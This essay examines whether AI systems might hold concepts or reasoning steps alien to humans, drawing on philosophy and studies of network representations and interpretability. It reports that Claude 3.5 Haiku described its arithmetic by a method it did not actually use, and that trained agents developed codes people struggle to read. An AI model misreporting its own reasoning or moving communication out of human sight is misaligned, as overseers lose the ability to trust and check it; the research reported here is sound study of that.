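Perfect coherence is out of reach in practice as well. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* sketches a proof that even detecting a Dutch book can be extremely hard. Suppose an agent offers bets on *n* statements, each of the form "p and not-q and r". Each bet costs 1 and pays *n* + 1 if its statement is true, so someone who buys them all pays *n*. If at least one statement has to be true whatever the facts are, the agent is certain to lose money. To rule this out, the agent must work out whether all the statements could be false together. With 1,000 basic facts, there are 2^1000 combinations to consider.

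Computer scientists know of no method that is fast for every problem of this kind, and most doubt that one exists. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check 2^1000 candidate proofs one by one. A superintelligence would face this limit too.

Bounded minds therefore need shortcuts, and the Dutch book argument doesn't determine which ones. Where people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a machine with a vast and exact memory might count cases instead, and its mistakes would differ from ours. A defender of the argument could reply that good shortcuts all approximate the same answer, so minds should disagree less as they improve. That is plausible where minds soon discover their mistakes, but less so where the answer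 depends on priors or on the choice of concepts. And if a superintelligence came close to coherence, it would follow the rules taught in statistics textbooks more closely than most people do.

### Universal explainers

In a 2019 essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, David Deutsch argues that a theory of credences misses the most important part of thinking, which is producing new guesses about why things happen. He says that updating credences can only choose among guesses a mind already has, or adjust them. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that minds create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. He concludes that every thinking entity, biological or artificial, must do this in fundamentally the same way.

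Deutsch also claims that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. An AGI is a machine that can think as broadly as a person. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and he takes the brain to be a universal computer, one that can emulate the computations of any other computer, as a laptop can run the software of an old games console. If so, a brain can carry out any computation an AGI can, unless it runs out of time or memory. He expects technology to equalise these limits for brains and AGIs, and he points out that people have used tools to help them think since the invention of writing.

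That conclusion is about computation and doesn't yet establish what people can understand. A patient clerk could work through an AGI's program by hand and write down its output without knowing what any of it meant. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In the discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a commenter gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extraordinarily fast. Given endless time and paper, the commenter could probably compute one of its larger values but wouldn't understand the result.

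In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. On this view, apes lack only the right program, so universal hardware can't explain why people understand quantum theory and apes don't. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that the human program can reach every explanation there is.

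Deutsch defends this premise in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in passages that the discussion thread quotes. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us overcome it, and that if it is anything else, the suggestion amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained. He compares that claim to believing in the supernatural. He thinks humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained, and that this ability arose in a single jump.

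But Rees suggested only that humans might be cognitively closed to those aspects of reality, not that nothing could explain them. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his own view wrong. He argues that nobody should believe in a limit on understanding without an explanation of why it exists. It is fair to demand that explanation from someone who asserts a particular limit, but not from someone who leaves the question open.

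Even if Deutsch is right about explanation, a difference in speed or memory can be so large that it might as well be a difference in kind. Aaronson compares reading one 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. How far a faster mind gets ahead depends on the problem. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about *n*² steps, so a machine a million times faster can multiply numbers a thousand times longer in the same time. On a problem where each additional item doubles the work, the same machine can handle only about 20 more items.

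Deutsch accepts that people are limited in this way. He says that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people can speed up their own thinking with whatever technology makes an AGI fast. Patel doubts that anyone can expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. Deutsch's claim that people and AGIs are equal therefore depends on human enhancements that don't exist yet.

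It is also unclear who would do the understanding. A commenter in the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* thread argues that if a person needs a pencil to keep track of an idea, the understanding may belong to the person and pencil combined. The commenter grants that slow additions to a brain could become part of the mind, but the enlarged mind might be no more able to explain its ideas to its earlier self than an adult is to explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner. Deutsch may have shown that people could come to understand a superintelligence with such additions, but that is little help to people who have to deal with one without them.

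### Thought that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson instead asked what could count as evidence of an alien way of thinking. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues that nobody can make good sense of the common claim that cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, meaning different systems of categories for organising experience.

He begins by linking schemes to languages. If we can translate someone's language into ours, we share a scheme, so a completely different scheme would need a language we couldn't translate at all. But how would we know it was a language? Speakers must have detailed beliefs and intentions to assert anything, and it seems unlikely that we could identify these without translating what the speakers said.

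Translation in turn depends on agreement. Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you, not that he has misjudged the boat. You can do this only because you assume that he sees and believes much the same things as you. An interpreter of an unknown language has to make the same assumption on a larger scale and take its speakers to be right about most things. Davidson calls this charity and says we have to use it if we want to understand anyone. An interpreter who uses this method could never have grounds to judge that the speakers' beliefs or concepts were radically different from ours.

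Davidson considers whether a chain of translators could give us access to a conceptual scheme we can't translate ourselves. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians are really translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. The same doubt would arise if people relied on one AI to interpret another that was too advanced for them to follow.

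Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had imagined a more extreme case in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), that of beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Some logicians of his time regarded the laws of logic as descriptions of how people happen to think, so they would have had to say that one set of laws held for us and another for these beings. Frege said he would call the beings' way of thinking a hitherto unknown kind of madness, because he thought the laws of logic prescribe how anyone must think to reach the truth.

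In "The Search for Logically Alien Thought" (1991), James Conant finds a tension in Frege's example. To contradict us, the beings would have to deny something we assert, and denying a claim means treating it as incompatible with some other claim, which already takes logic. If they lack logic, they aren't disagreeing with us, and it is hard to see why we should call what they do thinking. On this view, we have failed to describe a logically alien thinker that an AI might turn out to be. An AI could still use an unfamiliar formal system. Logicians already study systems that tolerate some contradictions, and people learn to use them.

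Davidson's argument doesn't prove that an AI would have our concepts. He says it would be just as wrong to say that all speakers share one conceptual scheme as to say that their schemes differ, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of them being the same either. He also allows that translation can fail in places, as when one language has a word with no equivalent in another, as long as enough of the rest succeeds to show where the gap is. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that agrees with us about cabbages and railways but has ten thousand concepts we lack.

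### Talking across the gap

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that AI systems could mean things that no human language can express. They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else into an AI system. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as cases of it. The factor may be a disease we haven't named yet, or it may be a cause that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other category we have.

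In that case we at least know that the AI is sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also describe a map-making AI that can redesign its methods. Its maps might come to combine space, time and politics in a single layout, using symbols that have no meaning on their own, until no person could read them or even recognise them as maps.

They give two reasons why Davidson's method of interpretation might fail with such a system. We might recognise that the system was classifying objects intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its own. The method also starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI may have neither.

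Even if an AI wrote fluent English, that would not settle whether it shares our basic rules. Davidson himself says that when people keep their old vocabulary, it is no evidence that they have kept their old concepts. Cappelen and Dever likewise argue that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean by that that Lucie is high risk. Eklund adds that a language can also look more alien than it is. In a language whose sentences consisted only of names, "Socrates Plato" might simply mean that Socrates is Plato. He believes that languages with a truly alien structure are possible, but mainly because he asks "why not?" and finds no good answer, which is hardly strong evidence that any AI will have one.

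Cappelen and Dever think we could communicate, at least imperfectly, with an AI that uses alien contents. One way is to find something of ours that corresponds to what the AI means. When someone says "ouch", they express pain without stating anything, but a listener can treat it as if they had said "I am in pain" and get most of what matters. Similarly, a description of a painting can be useful even though it leaves out part of what the painting shows.

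The other way is to add the AI's concept to our own language. We could easily coin a word, say "gloobish", for whatever the AI detects when its red light flashes, but that would only give us a label. For "gloobish" to express the AI's concept, our word would have to be connected to the AI's in the right way, and philosophers don't know what that connection would have to be. We would need experiments to find out whether people could actually learn such a concept from a machine.

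Even if all of these methods failed, there could still be a mind there, as Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so can never understand Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond their grasp, another might object that such talk was meaningless, but the first would be right. We could be in the same position with a superintelligence, and our failure to translate it might only reflect our own limits.

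Failing to understand something doesn't show that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever describe someone who says that their pet rock is announcing snow, and that crystals in its upper left corner give it this meaning. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or intentions, the owner answers that rocks have meanings in a different way from people. Cappelen and Dever reply that anyone who claims an alien kind of meaning has to explain why it counts as meaning at all, which the owner hasn't done.

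Such an explanation need not be a translation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory of meaning for neural networks should separate real content from mere correlation, account for how a network can get something wrong, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when researchers alter those states. An alien concept inside an AI could pass these tests, but the crystals in the rock fail them because nothing would count as the rock being mistaken about the snow.

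## Whether trained networks sort the world by human concepts

Researchers can test which concepts an existing network uses. Most of these tests compare which ordinary things, such as animals, tools and food, people and networks treat as similar. They show a large overlap in broad categories but differences in which features matter most.

### Finding dimensions from choices

Many of the studies use an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on one way of analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. There is no correct answer. One person may pick the flamingo because the other two are manufactured, and another may go by colour or size. Researchers can learn very little from one choice, but they can use millions to work out which features people rely on.

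To find those features, researchers give every object a score on each of several dimensions. They measure the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "soft", and the scores are cat (0.9, 0.8), snake (0.9, 0.1) and cushion (0, 0.9). Then:

Cat and snake: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.89

Cat and cushion: 0.9 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

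Snake and cushion: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The cat and the snake are the most similar pair, so the cushion is the odd one out. Now suppose that another judge gives softness twice as much weight:

Cat and snake: 0.81 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.97

Cat and cushion: 0 + 2 × 0.72 = 1.44

Snake and cushion: 0 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.18

This judge picks the snake as the odd one out. The two judges have the same dimensions and agree on how soft each object is, but they group the objects differently. A network could therefore have every dimension that people have and still sort things in ways that people wouldn't.

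In a real study, nobody knows the scores in advance. A computer starts with random ones and adjusts them until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Since people don't always answer the same way, the scores predict probabilities:

P(a pair is the most similar) = e^(similarity of that pair) / the sum of e^(similarity) over all three pairs

With the first set of similarities above, the cushion would be the odd one out about 44% of the time and the snake about 37% of the time. The fitting procedure allows no negative scores and favours solutions where each object scores on only a few dimensions, which makes the result easier to interpret. The dimensions start out unlabelled, and people then look at the objects that score highest on each one and give it a name such as "food-related" or "round".

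### Comparing people with two kinds of network

Two studies compare networks with the same set of about 4.7 million human judgments of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network can't follow instructions, so they inferred its choices from its internal activity. For each set of three photographs, they compared the activations in the next-to-last layer, treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar, and counted the third photograph as the odd one out. From 20 million of these choices, they recovered 70 dimensions for the network, compared with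 68 for people.

Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as food, technology, roundness and the colour green. But Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.55 between people's and the network's similarity scores for pairs of objects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, whereas the network relied more on how they look. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. The network's closest equivalent to the human "animal" dimension gave low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

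People and the network also often picked the same odd one out using different dimensions. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence of matching concepts. A concept that partly tracks cages could work well on ordinary photographs but fail on a photograph of an empty cage.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two systems, now several generations old, on the odd-one-out task. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 written descriptions of the objects and showed Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. Each system made about 4.7 million choices, from which the researchers recovered 66 dimensions. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a fairly low threshold, because at a correlation of 0.4 one set of scores accounts for only 16% of the variation in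 the other.

People, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Both systems lacked some human dimensions, such as "red" and "black", so a person might reject an object because of its colour, while GPT-3.5 judged by whether things were protective. The systems also grouped some things differently from people. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for livestock and wild animals. Gemini had an "insect-related" dimension that combined two human ones, "animal-related" and "disgusting". Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, even though both seem to fall under people's single "food-related" dimension in this task.

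Compared with an image classifier, people seem to care mainly about meaning, but compared with a language model they seem to care more about appearance. The human choices are the same in both studies, so the difference must come from the networks. VGG-16 learned from labelled photographs and GPT-3.5 from text, and each favours the kind of information it had most of. This suggests that the gap between people and networks depends more on a network's training data than on its being a machine.

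A study of words supports this explanation. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text came close to human ratings on features such as emotion, but not on features that depend on the senses or movement. In an earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, and the researchers linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. That training also seemed to improve ratings related to touch, a sense neither model has. If the researchers are right, a system with cameras and a body might sort everyday objects even more as people do.

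### Different dimensions or different weights

When a network sorts objects differently from people, it might lack a dimension that people use, or it might have the dimension but give it too little weight. Researchers can distinguish these cases by learning a linear transformation, a fixed rule for stretching and mixing the numbers inside a network. A very simple transformation would double the weight of softness. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), researchers fitted a linear transformation to human odd-one-out choices and tested it on held-out images. Agreement with people rose substantially, so these networks already contained much of the information that people use but weighted it differently.

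In a 2025 *Nature* paper, "Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels", Muttenthaler and colleagues noted that people organise concepts in levels, from fine distinctions between breeds of dog to broad ones between living and non-living things, and that vision networks don't capture all of these levels well. They trained one network to imitate human judgments and used it to adjust several others. The adjusted networks agreed with people more closely and also handled unfamiliar kinds of images better.

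Instructions may have a similar effect on language models. Du and colleagues suggest that prompting a model to attend to colour, for example, could bring its choices closer to people's. A model's usual way of sorting objects may therefore be only one of several it could use.

### Typical and untypical members

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. An orange is a typical fruit and a squash is a less typical one, as the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s by asking people to rate examples. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared the results of three classic studies of this kind, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with language models that have 300 million to 72 billion adjustable numbers. An algorithm grouped the items by the lists of numbers that each model assigns to words. In every model, the groups matched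 human categories much better than chance. But the models reflected typicality only modestly. The numbers for birds that people considered very typical weren't consistently closer to those for the word "bird" than the numbers for atypical birds were.

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models divide up the items. They scored each set of groups by

L = complexity + distortion

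where a lower score is better. Complexity measures how finely the groups divide the items. If there are eight items, two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit and eight groups of one have a complexity of 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress information aggressively, whereas people keep less tidy concepts that are more useful for explaining, communicating and acting.

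One reason to doubt this conclusion is that distortion depends on distances between the model's own lists of numbers, and the algorithm that formed the model's groups is designed to keep those distances small. The human categories were not formed this way, so they would probably have scored worse whatever strategy people use. The result would be stronger evidence if it also held for distances based on human judgments of similarity.

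The finding about typicality has a different weakness. Shani and colleagues used the numbers a model assigns to a word before its layers process it, partly because the people in the original studies also judged words without context. At this stage, "orange" has the same numbers whether it means the fruit or the colour. Typicality could still appear in later layers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead had models infer concepts from context. The resulting representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgments and closely matched patterns of brain activity.

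### Would other learners find the same concepts?

All these networks learned from material that people produced, so their overlap with human concepts could be a product of imitation. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a possible deeper explanation. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes it as the idea that basic features of the world lead almost all kinds of mind to the same concepts. Its main proponent, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A balloon contains a vast number of gas molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict most of what it will do. Any mind that wants to predict the balloon's behavior with little computation has a reason to keep track of those quantities and ignore the rest. Minsky argued that every mind needs some concepts of objects,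 and this hypothesis would help explain which ones.

Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, increasingly capable networks tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. For example, a network trained on photographs and one trained on text might both place cats near dogs and far from bridges. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, which capable networks learn to reconstruct.

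In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić checked whether the evidence for this convergence was partly an effect of network size. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks, which can make them seem more alike than they are. After correcting for this, the researchers found much weaker evidence that networks converge on one overall structure. However, networks still tended to place the same items closest to one another, which is possible even when their overall structures differ. The researchers call their alternative, that networks converge on these local relationships, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

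This agreement about neighbours is some evidence, though not strong evidence, for a principle like Minsky's sparseness, on which separate minds come across the same simple ideas. The networks aren't really independent, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text and images from the internet, and people chose what to write about and photograph. A better test would compare networks trained on data in which humans played no part.

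Networks can also classify things in the same way as one another but differently from people. Subtly altered photographs that one image classifier misclassifies are often misclassified by others too, so the classifiers have apparently learned some of the same patterns that people can't see. Pierucci and colleagues argue more generally that two separately trained systems could learn the same distinction even if people had no adequate way to describe it.

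*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that whether an AI shares our concepts depends on the kind of concept. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use, so once a system can do this reliably, its concept of a dog should stay much the same as it becomes more capable. But people keep replacing their concepts in physics and mathematics. Our idea of matter differs from that of the ancient Greeks, for example, even though our idea of a dog is close to theirs. According to the essay, an advanced AI is therefore likely to invent unfamiliar theoretical concepts. It is also likely to invent concepts that serve a particular purpose, like "pawn", which nobody would have come up with without a game to use it in.

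The odd-one-out studies mostly test everyday objects, where the essay predicts agreement, so they provide little evidence about whether a more advanced system would understand physics in alien terms.

### Does greater ability bring networks closer to people?

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reproduces a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah, which suggests that a network's concepts become clearer to people as its ability approaches the human level and more alien beyond it. If the world itself pushes minds towards certain concepts, networks might instead be expected to keep becoming more human-like as they improve.

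One relevant finding comes from research on reading. People take longer to read a word they didn't expect, and a language model can estimate how unexpected each word is:

surprisal = −log2 P(word, given the words before it)

In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared how long people spent reading each word with language models' estimates of its surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it. Larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times. In particular, their estimates implied that people spend less time on names than they do. Oh and Schuler suggested that the larger models had memorised so much text that they assigned relatively high probabilities to names that slow down human readers.

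This divergence is real, but it concerns expectations more than concepts. A historian is less surprised than other people by the name of an obscure bishop, but probably has the same concept of a bishop. The models in the study were also small by today's standards.

"Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology" (2025), by Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre, reports a similar turning point in vision. For years, networks that were better at recognising images also matched primate perception and brain activity more closely. On the three benchmarks the paper examines, this trend has levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. Linsley and his colleagues think the most accurate networks may be using visual strategies that primates don't. This is closer to evidence of different concepts than the reading result is,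 though a network could use unfamiliar visual clues to recognise a familiar category.

Colour names provide evidence in the other direction. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, by Imel and Zaslavsky, reports that when language models named colours in English, larger models trained to follow instructions agreed better with English speakers. The models could have been repeating what they had read, so the researchers also gave them invented colour words with random meanings. Each model learned the words from a few examples and then named colours itself, and its answers became the examples for the next round, much as a language passes from one generation to another. Over many rounds, the random vocabularies became more efficient, as they do in similar experiments with people. But only Gemini 2.0 matched the wide range of vocabularies that people produce, while the other models settled on simpler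 ones.

A network's size alone doesn't seem to determine how closely its categories match human ones. In Shani and colleagues' study, BERT, a family of early language models, matched human categories at least as well as some far larger models. A later version of *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which covers more than 40 models, reports the same advantage for "encoder" models like BERT, which read a whole passage at once instead of predicting it word by word. *Human alignment of neural network representations* likewise found that a vision network's size had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and the task it learned had a large effect.

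The results are compatible if a network gets closer to people while it needs human-like concepts to improve, and stops when other methods begin to work better. That would explain why vision networks approached human perception first and moved away later. Whether a superintelligence used human categories would probably depend largely on how much of its training still rewarded it for doing so.

### Concepts without a human counterpart

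Pierucci and colleagues define the possibility of alien concepts in terms of sets. Let M be all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and let H be those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The alien part, X, is whatever is left:

X = M \ H

If people can interpret everything in the model, X is empty. Human concepts that the model lacks don't appear in M at all.

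They then argue that models have room for far more distinctions than people can describe. A network's internal state at any point in a computation is a list of numbers. Any set of possible states defines a possible distinction, between the states inside the set and those outside it. Suppose there are infinitely many possible states. Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every subset of an infinite collection. But a numbered list can include every finite description, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. So there are more possible distinctions than descriptions, and some distinctions have no description.

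Real computers have only a finite number of internal states, so this version of the argument is an idealisation. With N states, there are 2^N possible distinctions, and people could in principle describe any of them by listing every state on one side. A network of ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, so it has 2^1024 possible distinctions. For a large language model, most of the lists would be too long for anyone to write down.

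Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is about which distinctions are possible, not which ones a network uses. The same reasoning would apply to human brains. If the activity of neurons can vary continuously, there are more possible distinctions between brain states than there are sentences, but people don't conclude from this that anyone has concepts no one else could understand. The reasoning even applies to whole numbers, since there are more sets of whole numbers than descriptions of such sets. The argument allows for alien concepts but gives no reason to think that any particular network has one.

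Pierucci and colleagues argue more convincingly that researchers' methods would mostly find familiar concepts even if a model contained many others. Researchers usually begin with something people already understand, such as refusal or truthfulness, and search for a matching pattern inside the model. Methods that start without a human concept often still judge a pattern by whether people can label it. Pierucci and colleagues compare the apparent lack of unfamiliar concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. Researchers may have missed these concepts because they searched only where they expected to find human ones.

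The odd-one-out studies partly avoid this problem, because their dimensions come from a network's choices and people name them only afterwards. Du and colleagues judged 60 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 57 of Gemini's to be easy to interpret. Four of the 66 human dimensions were also hard to interpret, so a model dimension that nobody can name isn't necessarily an alien concept. It may be a mixture of several ordinary ones. Researchers who report an uninterpretable pattern in a model should therefore say how often the same method produces one in people.

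To find alien concepts, Pierucci and colleagues propose testing patterns in a model's activity before trying to interpret them. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many different inputs, then strengthen or remove it and see whether the model's output changes in a specific and repeatable way. They would also make random changes of the same size to check whether the effect comes from this pattern or from disturbing the network in general. They would then repeat the test on new data without changing the procedure. A pattern would count as a candidate alien concept only if it passed all these tests and attempts to interpret it gave weak or inconsistent answers.

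Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model with a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People might say that all of these overturn an expectation, but the model could be tracking something more exact that this phrase only approximates. They don't claim to have found an alien concept in any model.

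The last condition in their test is hard to apply because it relies on people failing to interpret a pattern. They may fail because they have no such concept, or because nobody has yet thought to try the right one. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so a puzzling pattern might be several familiar concepts combined. A network may also represent a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle in calculations.

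### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a method, the Jacobian lens, for studying which of a model's representations can be put into words. They use it to look for patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's text. They found that these patterns occupy a specific part of the model's activity, which they call J-space. Pierucci and colleagues note that Gurnee's team describes J-space as a form of global workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available, including for speech.

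Activity outside J-space isn't necessarily alien. The human brain adjusts balance and picks out the edges of objects in ways that people can't report but scientists can describe in ordinary terms. A model could likewise hold a familiar fact in a form that has no direct effect on its words.

Another technique, the natural language autoencoder, measures how much of a model's activity can be put into words. One part of the system describes the activity in ordinary language, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The difference between the original and the reconstruction shows how much the description left out. Davidson doubted that we could recognise a way of thinking we couldn't translate, but here researchers can measure a failure of translation without knowing what is missing. A large difference wouldn't prove that the model had an alien concept, because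 descriptions of familiar things also omit detail, as when a witness describes a face.

Future training could make such failures more common. Lee, Cho and Kiela trained AI agents to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents' messages stayed useful to them but drifted from normal language. In experiments by Kottur and colleagues, agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Ohmer and colleagues found that such communication can also make the agents' internal representations more alike and give more prominence to the features the messages are about.

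Pierucci and colleagues infer that AI systems trained to cooperate could come to share useful concepts that have no human counterpart. None of these experiments shows that this has happened. A code that people can't read may still express human concepts, as a cipher does, so researchers would have to examine the agents' internal representations to find out whether their concepts had also changed.

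## Whether AI systems reason by human steps

A machine could share our concepts but move from one belief to another by different steps. To find out, researchers have to distinguish between a system's answer, its explanation and the computation that produced the answer. Suppose three people work out 18 × 5. One uses the method taught in school. Another halves 18 and multiplies by ten. The third uses a phone but claims to have used the halving method. All three answer 90, and the second and third give the same explanation, but each person reached the answer differently.

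Anyone can read a language model's answer and explanation, but the computation that produces them takes place in the network's activity. Researchers have traced parts of this computation in a few cases, and simple addition is one of the clearest.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a simplified stand-in for the model out of "features", components that often respond to something people can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they mapped which features activated which others. They then tested the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected.

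When the model adds 36 and 59, two computations run side by side. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds only its last digit:

Rough size: about 36 + about 60 → about 92

Last digit: (ends in 6) + (ends in 9) → ends in 5

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate that is off by less than 5 would lead to the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart.

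Neither computation carries a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They checked which features had produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same ones as before, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through adjustments that made its predictions more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method.

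The model's method partly resembles human arithmetic. People also memorise the sums of single digits, and many estimate a total to check a bill, but they don't normally use the estimate in place of carrying. People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but almost all denied that its position had affected their choice.

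The model also uses its addition steps in many settings, as a person would. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 became active when the model was about to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

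Some of the model's other computations look more like human reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for "capital" to reach Austin. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, it answered Sacramento. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", and these influenced the line. The model didn't write down these intermediate steps, so reasoning that stays inside a network may still resemble human reasoning.

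These examples may make the model seem more human than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The method also depends on people being able to label features, so it would probably miss steps that people can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues see the same bias in the search for alien concepts.

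### Addition on a circle

Researchers understand a much smaller network more completely. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a network they had trained only to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network learned from sums and their answers, without any human text.

It solved the problem with trigonometry. Each number corresponds to an angle on a circle, and the network represented the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network could do by multiplying, using these identities:

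cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

An ordinary clock shows how this works. Measured clockwise from twelve, eleven o'clock is at 330°, which has a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of −0.5. Three hours is a turn of 90°, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. So:

cos(sum) = 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5

sin(sum) = (−0.5) × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or two o'clock.

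With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart and are easy to confuse. The network therefore used several circles, each with its own step *w* from one number to the next, and in effect scored every possible answer *c* by

score(c) = the sum, over all the circles, of cos(w × (a + b − c))

A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the top score on every circle. A wrong answer may score almost as high on one circle but will score low on others.

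Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a similar mechanism in another model, which also represents numbers as positions on a set of circles. To add 6 and 8, the model finds the remainder of the sum for each circle separately. The remainder is 0 on a circle of two, 4 on a circle of five and 4 on a circle of ten. The circle of ten gives the last digit of 14, as one of the two computations does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

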